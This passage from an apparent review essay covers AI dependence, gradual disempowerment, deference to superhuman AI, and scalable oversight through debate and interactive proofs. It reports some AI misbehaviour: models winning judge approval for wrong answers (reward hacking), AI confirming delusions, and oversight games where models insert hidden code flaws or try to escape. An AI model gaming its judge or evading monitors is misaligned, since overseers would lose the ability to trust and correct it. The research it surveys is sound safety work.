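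Larger and later studies found similar results, but their evidence about causes is weaker. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI on request, then without it again. They asked for help more often when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once the AI was removed, although people who found the puzzles hard may have been more likely to ask. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users who showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users who had made the rosters of elite contests. People can apparently use AI heavily and still become very good, perhaps because those contests ban AI and so select people who kept practising.

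According to the 2026 review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, experiments that measure learning have at most about a thousand participants, while records of how millions of people use AI seldom show what they learned. All these experiments study things that people can do without AI, so they can show whether the best alternative to AI gets worse, but not what happens when there is no alternative.

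### Reliance in ordinary conversations

Some people may depend on AI for everyday decisions as well as for work. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations people had with it in one week of December 2025. Their reliance scale runs from people who function normally without the AI to people who say they can't get through the day without it. Users at the extreme asked whether to shower or eat first.

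The researchers looked mainly for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe kind, in which the AI confirmed delusions or made up information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. In 0.018% of conversations, users showed signs of having acted against their own values on the AI's advice, often by sending a message it had written, which they later regretted. Milder cases occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and under 1% of those about software development.

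Users rated conversations with this potential more favorably than average, so training an AI to win approval could make the problem worse. Such cases became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed too. Because the study looked at each conversation separately, it can't show whether anyone became more dependent over time, or how they would have managed without Claude.

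### Gradual disempowerment

Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, two of that study's researchers, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, which extends the worry about dependence to whole societies. It argues that people could permanently lose influence over their future even if no AI ever tried to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, and ask why. Part of the answer is deliberate control, such as voting and boycotts. The other part is that these systems have always needed people:

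- **Economies.** Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, which they get mainly by working. Consumer spending is about 70% of US national output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. If AI did the work, most people would lose their wages and with them their influence over what firms make.
- **States.** Governments need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and a public that mostly obeys the law willingly. This need helped to bring about public education and wider political rights. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to citizens.
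- **Cultures.** Ideas have needed people to spread them, so beliefs that destroyed their followers tended to die out. AI systems could keep such beliefs going.

Losses in one area could then speed up losses in another. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers could weaken the laws and attitudes that protect workers by spending those profits on lobbying and advertising. People might remain rich while their share of influence shrinks or, in a worse outcome, AI businesses might outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

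*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people who depend on AI systems as permanently disempowered only if they have also permanently lost every realistic means of regaining their influence.

### Whether everyone would lose influence

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who also warned of AI-enabled coups, objects that income workers lose would go to the people who own the AIs rather than to the AIs themselves, and governments could tax it. He therefore expects a small number of people to hold most of the power. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans by AI that does what people intend is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

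Defenders of the argument reply that ownership protects people only as far as a state is willing to enforce it, and that formal power can become empty. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it. The example also counts against them, because British kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution rather than gradually and unnoticed. Even if Davidson's objection is right, people who own nothing still lose their influence, to shareholders instead of AIs.

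Duvenaud argued in an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin that competition could push people to hand over control even if everyone's AI served its owner faithfully. Davidson replied in his notes that only a few dozen people lead the main states and AI companies, and that honest AI advisers would warn them in time. Having few parties helps but may not be enough. The United States and the Soviet Union knew the danger of nuclear weapons, yet they built tens of thousands of warheads and took decades to agree on deep cuts.

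Davidson also thinks people can deal with gradual problems as they appear, but this is harder if the cost of giving up a system keeps rising. By the time the accounting firm has a reason to give up its AI, doing so costs more than twice as much as it would have in the first year.

The law paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) answers that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and can redistribute the gains. The dispute is over whether votes keep their force when a state no longer needs its voters. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, compares such a state to one that lives on oil revenue. It says most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. They fit the milder outcome better, because their governments spend heavily on citizens but give them little say. Norway was a democracy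 before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions can survive sudden wealth, although Norway still needs its citizens' work.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the scenario for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People who see their influence shrinking organise, protest and change the law, and he expects serious conflict well before any quiet decline could finish. This makes a quiet decline less plausible, but it doesn't show that the protesters would win. Strikes have been one of their main ways of applying pressure, and these would have no force if machines did the work.

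Others ask whether losing influence would be bad. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's online post about the paper, pointed out that aristocrats lost relative power in the industrial revolution and that few people regret it. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, who had had little say in how they were governed. The comparison will seem weak to anyone who thinks AIs have no similar claim to govern.

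### Electricity, calculators and specialists

People already depend heavily on things most of them don't understand. A city without electricity soon has trouble supplying water, and few patients could check a surgeon's work. If such dependence is acceptable, dependence on AI might be too.

The usual reply is that some people can understand, repair or replace these older systems. Engineers can rebuild a power station, and one surgeon can judge another's work. Anyone who knows arithmetic can check a calculator, and Kulveit and colleagues add that a person still has to decide what to calculate. If an AI could do work that no person could, nobody could take over when it failed or its owner refused to provide it.

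The reply is right about an important difference but overstated, because people can keep many of the things that only an AI can find. If an AI discovers a drug and publishes the formula, chemists can keep making the drug after someone switches the AI off. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026 will remain valid without Claude. People would depend on the AI only where they need it to keep working, for example to design a new treatment each time a virus changes.

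Even then, they could go back to how they lived before, unless they had used the new service to build something that the old methods can't support. Synthetic fertiliser, for example, helps to feed roughly half the world's population, so giving it up now would be far worse than never having had it. That dependence is fairly safe because thousands of chemists know how to make fertiliser. If as many people came to live on crops that only an AI could protect from disease, they would have no such experts to turn to.

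People who rely on an AI for something they cannot do themselves might still be able to replace it with another AI. They can train a new one without understanding how the first one works, just as the developers of AlphaZero could train a new copy without knowing its chess concepts. This works as long as people keep the chips, the data and the skill to build one. They would lose this safeguard if only one company had the means to build such systems, or if AIs designed their successors and no engineer could still do it.

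People can recover old skills if someone has preserved them. The US Naval Academy dropped its course in navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly out of fear that an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. The Academy could do this because the method was in books and some officers still knew it. People could not recover a method that had only ever existed inside an AI unless they had studied it while the AI was still running.

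## Giving instructions to an AI whose options people cannot conceive

People who rely on an AI still have to tell it what they want. This is easy if they can picture the possible results and choose among them. But if the AI's best options involve things people have no concepts for, they can't ask for those options, or judge them when the AI proposes them. It is then unclear in what sense they still run their own lives.

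Philosophers use the term "personal autonomy" for running one's own life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), autonomous people live by reasons and motives that are their own and not the product of manipulation. Most accounts require competence, such as the ability to reason and control oneself. Many also require authenticity, often explained as the ability to reflect on one's desires and endorse them. Autonomy differs from freedom in Pettit's sense, because a slave with a kind master lacks that freedom even if the slave always acts on his own reasons.

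Philosophers disagree about whether people who freely choose to live under someone else's command, as a soldier might, remain autonomous. Some think they do if they chose after reflection and without manipulation, while others think they don't because they have given up their independence. On the first view, people who hand decisions to an AI could also remain autonomous. But if they can't conceive of what the AI might do, they know much less than a soldier does about what they are agreeing to.

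### Humans who serve ants

Nobody can give an example of an option that people cannot conceive, so the computer scientist Conitzer (2025), in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, puts humans in the AI's place. He imagines that ants have made humans serve them, and writes seven short memoirs by such humans. He assumes that the ants' method of control works, and asks whether the ants would get what they want, as they understand it.

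In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, but learn nothing beyond these tasks. When a disease starts killing the ants, the humans don't know what to do. In the third, the humans are allowed to study the world in their spare time, and they identify the fungus responsible. But their duties stay the same, so they don't treat the disease, and they build fewer bridges as the colonies collapse.

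In the fourth and fifth memoirs, the humans may use what they have learned, within limits. In the fourth, they may only give advice. They manage to tell the ants where food and predators are, but can't explain infection. Conitzer compares this to proposals for an AI that only answers questions. In the fifth, the humans may act, but only in ways the ants would recognise. They can steer an infected ant away from its colony but may not develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies die.

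The other three memoirs give the humans more freedom. In the second, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land and release them beside the colonies to spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants first. AI researchers have long worried about machines that earn rewards in unintended ways. The researchers can usually see afterwards what went wrong, but the ants could not understand an anteater farm even then.

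In the sixth, the humans may change anything except the ant hill and certain other things that ants care about. They fill Mars with laboratories and spread through the galaxy to protect the ants from new diseases, meteorites and eventually the ageing sun. The ants know nothing about this. They might have liked to live on other planets too, but that would require different ant hills.

In the seventh, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would probably like to travel at nearly the speed of light to see other colonies develop faster. At 99% of the speed of light, about seven years would pass at home for every year on board. The Council's members disagree about this, and there may be no right answer, because an ant that understood relativity would be a very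 different creature. If the Council maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own idea of what is good for them.

### The argument behind the memoirs

Applied to people and AI, the argument is roughly this:

1. A superintelligent AI will have important options that people cannot conceive and that it cannot explain to them.
2. People can give instructions only in their own concepts.
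3. If they restrict the AI to actions they understand, they lose the benefit of those other options.
4. If they don't, the AI has to decide how their concepts and wishes apply to options they can't conceive, and there may be no definite answer.

So no instruction gives people both the full benefit of such an AI and control over how it uses its options. People might settle for less than the full benefit, which Conitzer allows as long as they admit what they are giving up.

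They might also do better than the memoirs suggest by asking for results instead of actions. An ant that can tell a living nestmate from a dead one could reward humans for keeping its nestmates alive. Humans would then have a reason to develop the antifungal drug, even though no ant could understand it, and no reason to breed anteaters. Similarly, mathematicians can state the Riemann hypothesis exactly without knowing how to prove it.

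But such instructions protect only what people think to mention. Humans rewarded for keeping ants alive might seal them in boxes. The ants could forbid boxes, and then whatever the humans tried next. They would end up with a list of protected things like the one in the sixth memoir, with each rule covering a danger they could imagine or had already met.

### How far beyond people the AI would have to be

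Conitzer suspects that many AI alignment researchers have something less extreme in mind. They may, for example, expect AI to go only a little beyond people, perhaps understanding every subject about as well as a talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. With enough effort and help, people could then still contribute to decisions, and the first premise would be false.

He finds this unlikely, partly because humans appeared so recently and partly because physicists have trouble making sense of quantum mechanics, a difficulty Horgan also cites. Grandmasters have learned some of AlphaZero's concepts, which is slight evidence against his view.

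AI might instead far surpass people only in certain abilities, such as speed or engineering. It could then kill everyone by releasing an organism, using only concepts that people already have. This would be at least as dangerous, but it is a different problem. People understand death from disease and can forbid an AI to cause it, so the difficulty is making the AI obey.

A third possibility is that AI surpasses people intellectually but does not know what it is like to be human. It might know everything about the brain without knowing how anything feels, like a scientist who has studied colour while living in a black-and-white room. People would then know something important that the AI didn't, and the AI would have to learn it from them. But people can describe only experiences they have had, so they could not tell the AI how they would feel about options they cannot conceive, just as an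 ant could not say in advance how it would feel about a trip on a fast spaceship.

The comparison with ants also exaggerates the gap in communication. On AI Impacts' blog, Grace (2023) estimates that a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day if people could make them the offer. People can barely communicate with ants, but AI can talk to people. Trade needs few shared concepts, though giving good instructions probably needs more. Still, people can tell an AI to stop, wait or leave something alone even if they can't understand its reasons.

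Finally, the argument excludes cognitive enhancement. Conitzer assumes that people's brains stay roughly as they are and that AI helps them think only by communicating with them. If people could enlarge their minds, as Deutsch expects, they might later be able to judge options that they can't conceive today.

But people would have to choose enhancement before they could understand what it would show them, and it might change what they wanted as well as what they understood. An enhanced person's approval of a plan might no longer represent the views of unenhanced people. Enhancement could also arrive after the AI had made the most important decisions.

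### Two ways to defer

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of deferring to minds that understand far more than people do. In concrete deference, people keep their own questions and expect the better-informed minds to answer them, for example by finding which drugs work against a cancer. In sublime deference, people expect those minds to think about things no person has thought of, in ways people can't follow. Such minds might replace people's questions instead of answering them. For example, people in 1500 might have expected their descendants to discover the best methods of exorcism, not to question whether demons exist. Carlsmith thinks both kinds of deference are appropriate, because people's present concepts are often good and better understanding won't overturn all of them.

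Concrete deference fits easily with autonomy. A patient can ask how long she is likely to live if she has an operation and if she doesn't, then weigh the answer against her own plans. Sublime deference is harder to reconcile with autonomy, but it can still serve a person's own aims. Suppose a father in 1500 wanted an exorcist for his son's seizures and someone gave the boy a modern epilepsy drug instead. The father would not have understood the treatment, but he could have seen the seizures stop, which was what he wanted. If an option concerned something that nobody had ever wanted or feared, the AI would have no such wish to guide it.

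Even concrete deference leaves people to decide what to do with their own opinions. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers the view that a reliable AI's verdict should replace a person's own reasons entirely. The argument for this is that if the AI is right more often, adding one's own judgement risks making the result worse. Lange prefers to weigh both. He would have people defer by default, but hold back if

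- the question lies outside the field in which the AI has proved reliable,
- the AI has shown bias or repeated errors,
- an equally reliable authority disagrees, or
- they have reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

Suppose an AI answers a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time and a doctor 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that the AI is right and the doctor wrong is 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285, and the chance of the reverse is 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035. When they disagree, the AI is right about 89% of the time (0.285 / (0.285 + 0.035)). When they agree, they are right about 98% of the time. The doctor should follow the AI in both cases unless she has some further reason not to, but she can be more confident in its answer when it matches her own.

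If people can't conceive of an option, they have no opinion of their own to weigh, and Lange's approach gives the same result as the view he rejects. His safeguards also weaken. People can't establish that an AI is reliable in a field where they wouldn't recognise success. They could consult a second AI, but this helps only if the two don't make the same mistakes. People may also defer to an AI for poor reasons. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that they treat both an AI's answer and its explanation of that answer as authoritative. A fluent explanation could then lead people to trust the AI more than its record justifies.

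### When an AI cannot simply ask

An AI that was unsure how to apply a human concept could ask people. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, uses manipulation to show why this may not work. Philosophers have no precise account of where persuasion becomes manipulation, and an AI that can predict people's reactions will face cases unlike any that people have met. It may be unable to explain a case to them, or may not have time. It may also foresee that they would approve if asked one way and object if asked another, so its choice of wording would determine their answer.

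In such cases the AI itself has to extend the concept, and Carlsmith wants it to do so the way people would on reflection. He expects a superintelligence to know how they would do it, and thinks the harder part is making it want to reason that way. But an AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to know that people don't want it to kill them or lie about its motives. Developers could first build AIs that reliably avoid such obvious wrongs, then use them to help with harder questions. The question of manipulation is more urgent, because people would be talking to those AIs the whole time.

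One reader objected that people disagree so much about philosophy that many human ways of doing it must be wrong. Developers would have to impose one tradition on everyone or reproduce the disagreements.

### Why moral realism matters

Whether people can safely leave such decisions to an AI depends partly on moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. Conitzer suggests that if moral realism is true, people may feel more comfortable in the hands of a superintelligence, because it is more likely than they are to work out what is right. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* adds that AI might make rapid progress in philosophy because philosophy needs no experiments.

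But realism implies only that there is something to discover. The AI would also have to discover it and act on it, and people would have to accept the result. Conitzer asks whether people would still accept it if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards.

If realism is false, an AI can't find the right answer just by thinking harder, because what is right depends on what someone values. Carlsmith gives the example of using pigs in medical experiments. People could extend their values to this case in different ways without anyone making a factual mistake, and still care a great deal which way an AI chose.

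Conitzer thinks deference is less comfortable if there is no moral truth, since the AI would then have none to guide it when people's instructions went wrong. This is a serious problem if the AI's values differ from people's. But an AI that aimed at what people would endorse on reflection would still have something to guide it, and a moral discovery would not lead it to sacrifice them for lizards. However, there may be no fact about whether people would endorse an option they could never understand.

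Many people are uneasy about deferring to anyone on moral questions, and this unease can be used to argue against moral realism. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* sets out the argument that if realism is true, there are moral experts, and deferring to them should not be suspicious; since it does seem suspicious, realism must be false.

The argument is valid, but its second premise is doubtful. A judge might pass the right sentence only because a wise adviser told her it was just, but then she could not tell the prisoner why it was right. That is troubling even if the adviser is a real expert. Even if realism is true and an AI never makes a moral mistake, people who always deferred to it would give up acting on reasons they understand, which is part of what makes autonomy valuable.

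### Consenting to what one does not understand

Patients already agree to treatment they don't understand. Informed consent replaced "doctor knows best" during the 20th century (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Informed Consent*), but patients are often still poorly informed. In *Limitations of informed consent in routine clinical practice*, Bär, Bock and colleagues (2025) asked patients at a Leipzig clinic who had just talked to an anaesthetist to name the type of anaesthetic, one of its risks and the alternatives. Of 366 patients, 197 got at least one answer wrong, but the anaesthetists believed that 94% of those 197 had understood.

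*Quality of an Informed Consent Prior to a Surgical Intervention?* (Kurt, Ucar and Atac, 2016) found that only 25.7% of 400 patients in Ankara could name their operation three days after having it. This tests memory as well as understanding. Patients can also overestimate how much they know. In one clinical trial reviewed in *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), 51% of participants thought they knew a lot about the trial, but only 14% showed that level of knowledge on a test.

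*Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (Dougherty, 2020) points out that if no reform can make patients understand what doctors tell them, insisting on understanding would rule out valuable treatment. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (Millum and Bromwich, 2018) argues that valid consent requires people to understand only three things: that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are consenting to. For the third, both sides must have the same understanding of what the patient is permitting. For example, a patient who agrees to a blood test permits a needle in her arm but not a hug. A volunteer can consent to an experimental vaccine although nobody yet knows whether it works.

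On this account, people could validly consent to an injection from an AI even if nobody understood how it worked, but not to something the AI could not describe in terms they shared. Millum and Bromwich imagine a patient who agrees to let a doctor "draw" his blood because he thinks she wants to sketch it. If an AI had to describe an inconceivable option in the nearest human words, people might misunderstand what they were agreeing to just as badly. They also could not ask a human expert for a second opinion, as surgical patients can.

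### Deciding for people who will never understand

When patients can't consent at all, relatives or doctors decide for them. They either try to choose what the patient would have chosen (substituted judgement) or choose what would be best for the patient (the best-interests standard). The ants' Council uses substituted judgement, which is difficult even among humans. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, cite a review in which relatives and other surrogates misjudged patients' wishes about end-of-life care in at least a third of cases.

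Wilkinson and colleagues ask whether an AI should predict what children will want when they are older. They discuss Hannah Jones, a British girl who refused a heart transplant, later accepted one, and said at 18 that she was glad she had changed her mind. A child like Hannah can eventually confirm or reject a prediction. But if a patient will never be able to make such decisions, nobody can check the prediction, and researchers cannot ask adults who were once in the same position and now have that ability. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that doctors should follow such a patient's best interests and give some weight to the patient's present wishes.

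People might never understand some of an AI's options, just as the ants will never understand relativity. By the same reasoning, the Council should ask what is good for the ants instead of guessing what they would want. How safe that is depends again on whether moral realism is true. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) raises a similar difficulty for AI that simulates the wishes of patients who can no longer decide. If a patient has left relevant evidence, relatives can examine it directly, and if not, the AI may produce a plausible answer that doesn't reflect the patient's values.

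Guardianship is for people who can't make the decision themselves. Adults who could not follow an AI's reasons could still run the rest of their lives. Under medical ethics, a competent adult can normally refuse treatment even if everyone else is sure she will regret it. If people had the same right against an AI, they could refuse any option they didn't understand. They would lose some benefits, as the ants do in the fifth memoir, but the choice would be their own. Such a right would work less well for options that affect everyone, such as a plan to change the climate, because some people would have to live with what others had accepted.

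People might instead try an option and see whether they are glad of it later. However, Wilkinson and colleagues warn that decisions can shape later preferences. A teenager may build an identity around a choice and approve of it for that reason, though the opposite choice would have come to seem just as right. If an AI's action changed what people valued, their later approval would be poor evidence that the AI had given them what they wanted.

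## Checking answers that people could not have found

People can't judge an option they can't conceive of, but many of an AI's answers will concern things they understand, such as whether a program works or a bridge will hold. People may still be able to judge these answers when the AI is more capable than they are, because a weak checker can sometimes test someone who sees or knows far more.

A standard classroom example, which appears in Columbia University's *Zero Knowledge Proof in a Nutshell* and the University of Maryland's *Zero-knowledge proofs*, has a colour-blind checker called Victor and two balls that differ only in colour. Peggy says she can tell them apart. Victor shows her one ball in each hand, puts both behind his back, and secretly swaps them or leaves them as they are. He then asks her whether he swapped them. If Peggy can see the difference, she is right every time. If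 she can't, she has to guess, and her chance of passing 20 rounds by luck is

(1/2)²⁰ = 1 / 1,048,576

or less than one in a million.

Victor ends up nearly certain that the balls differ, though he can't see the difference and still doesn't know which one is red. He can run the test because he always knows the right answer to his own question. But the test shows only that Peggy can tell the balls apart. If one of them had a scratch, she could pass without seeing colours.

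Victor also makes his random choices after Peggy has made her claim. A powerful searcher can beat a fixed check by trying candidates until one wrongly passes, but Peggy can't search for answers to swaps that Victor hasn't made yet.

### Interactive proofs

Computer scientists generalise this test as an interactive proof, in which a checker questions a prover about a statement. The checker follows the rules and can make random choices, but it must run in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the statement's length. The prover has unlimited computing power but may lie. An honest prover must be able to convince the checker of any true statement, and no prover may be able to convince it of a false one, except with a very small probability.

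Around 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the set of yes-or-no problems for which such a proof exists. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE includes working out who wins a board game with a reasonable limit on the number of moves, even if there are far too many possible games to examine. A checker who could only read a written proof, without asking questions, could probably settle far fewer problems, though nobody has proved this.

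The main tool behind the theorem lets a checker test an enormous sum without adding it up. A tiny case shows how. Let

g(x, y) = x + xy + 2y

and suppose a prover claims that the values of g add up to 8 when x and y each take the values 0 and 1. The true total is 7.

1. The checker asks for a formula in x alone, with the two values of y already added together. The true formula is 3x + 2. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 7, so the lying prover has to send a different one, such as 4x + 2.
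2. The checker picks a random number for x, say 10. The false formula gives 42, and the prover now has to defend that figure.
3. The checker asks for a formula in y with x fixed at 10. The true one is 12y + 10, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 32. The prover sends 22y + 10, which gives the 42 it needs.
4. The checker picks a random number for y, say 7. The prover's formula gives 164. The checker works out g(10, 7) directly and gets 94, which exposes the lie.

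Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the checker picks each number at random from a million possibilities, a false formula gives the same value as the true one at most one time in a million. With 30 variables instead of two, the sum would have over a billion terms, but the checker would need only 30 rounds and a single calculation of g.

The theorem does not show how to build an honest prover, which may need more computing power than any real machine will ever have. The method also works only for questions with an exact mathematical meaning.

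### Debate before a weaker judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a version for questions in ordinary language. Two AI systems each give an answer, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave more true, useful information, and that system wins while the other loses. If Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, the judge may prefer Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob can reply that an express service takes two weeks. The judge has to assess only this line of argument, not everything that matters in choosing a holiday.

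Counting primes shows why a short debate can settle a large question. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499 primes below one million, which is one too many. The judge asks her how many lie in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to her total, so at least one of them is false, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. After at most 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Alice can't win with a false total if Bob always knows which half is wrong.

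Irving and colleagues showed that with perfect play, debate before a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the same set as for interactive proofs. The judge may need to read very little of the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, analysed a debate in which one side writes out a whole computation and the other points to a single step as wrong. If the computation has s elementary steps, the judge needs to read at most

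log₂(s) + 3

bits. For a billion steps that is about 33 bits: 30 to say which step is in dispute, and three to check it.

These results apply to ideal debaters. In practice, debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say experiments are needed to find out whether this is true in any particular setting.

The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. When those pixels were chosen at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater each committed to a digit and took turns revealing pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. If the dishonest debater did not have to commit to one false answer, the figure fell to 74.4%. These results were encouraging, but the debaters could not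 lie about the pixels, and no person judged the debates.

### Experiments with people and programs as judges

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people alone. Scalable oversight means supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most relevant tasks.

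Results for debate were less consistent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews the earlier studies. Debate often helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see, but it helped much less when the judge had the same information. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from giving the judge hidden evidence, rather than from helping the judge evaluate reasoning that would be too difficult to assess alone.

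Elasky and colleagues tested the harder case with programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full. A stronger model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale in three of five pairings, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two. Later rounds of argument added almost nothing to the first critique. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. This explanation is plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish it.

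*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment with human judges. In it, 507 people chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical subject, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false general belief about the subject.

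| What participants saw or did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI adviser arguing for an assigned answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, judged individually | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate led people to correct their answers, but the result is weaker than it looks. The percentages for individual judges fit 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after. If 92 people guessed, they would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. The debate group also started below 50%, so even random changes of mind would have raised its score a little, which was not true of the group with one adviser. The votes are more encouraging, though group discussion after the debate added nothing.

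Carro and colleagues also found that people were right more often when they were confident. Judges who had seen a debate, including those who went on to discuss it, were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75% of the time when they were at least 85% confident. People could therefore use debate to settle the questions on which they felt sure and leave the rest open, though judges were that confident in only 27.6% of their answers.

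AI judges did not benefit as reliably. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, an experiment with 369 human judges, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that changes in the style of argument moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

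Some judges may do better when AI advisers cooperate than when they debate. In collaborative disagreement resolution, two AI advisers work through their disagreements step by step instead of trying to win. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that this method beat debate by 6.3% on average when the judge was weakest, but did slightly worse than debate with stronger judges.

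### Using debate to train an AI

A judge's mistakes matter more in training, because a model that earns rewards for convincing the judge has thousands of chances to learn what the judge gets wrong. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind by training a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge never saw the correct answers, but the researchers had them and could measure how often the judge was wrong.

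Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to win approval for wrong answers. The researchers then trained the same model to act as a critic too, with a reward for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. The judge now stayed accurate for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it for actually correct answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the difference:

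(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The gain in best accuracy is small. It matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak, because people who train an AI on questions without known answers can't tell when to stop.

This success depended on limiting the critic to 150 words or fewer. Without a limit, the critic soon won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters trained with current methods will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. But a short limit can stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. The researchers add that their judge and debaters were similar models, and that people who oversee a far more capable AI may make quite different mistakes than the judge model did.

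### What happens as the gap grows

Most experiments test one or two gaps in ability between overseer and system. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap widens. Many language models played four games, each model sometimes as the overseer and sometimes as the system trying to defeat oversight.

They rated the models' skill in each role with the Elo system from chess. If an overseer has rating E_G and its opponent has rating E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

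1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

The overseer has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal and about a 9% chance when it is 400 points behind. They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers. The same gap in general ability led to different rating gaps in different games. In the debate game, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters gained almost no advantage. In a game about hidden flaws in computer code, greater ability helped the side inserting the flaws more than the side looking for them.

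The paper also considers a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Every link has to succeed, so two links that each succeed 90% of the time both succeed only 81% of the time. The estimates below are for a total gap of 400 points in general ability, using the number of links that gives the best chance of success.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
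|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is hardly better than guessing, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The other games have far lower success rates, but random play would almost never win them. Engels and colleagues expect success to fall further as the gap grows.

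These figures are not forecasts for real systems, because the games were simple, the models acted deceptively only because their instructions told them to, and the estimates assume that the straight-line trends fitted to those models continue. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that an overseer who does well against a slightly stronger system will do well against a much stronger one.

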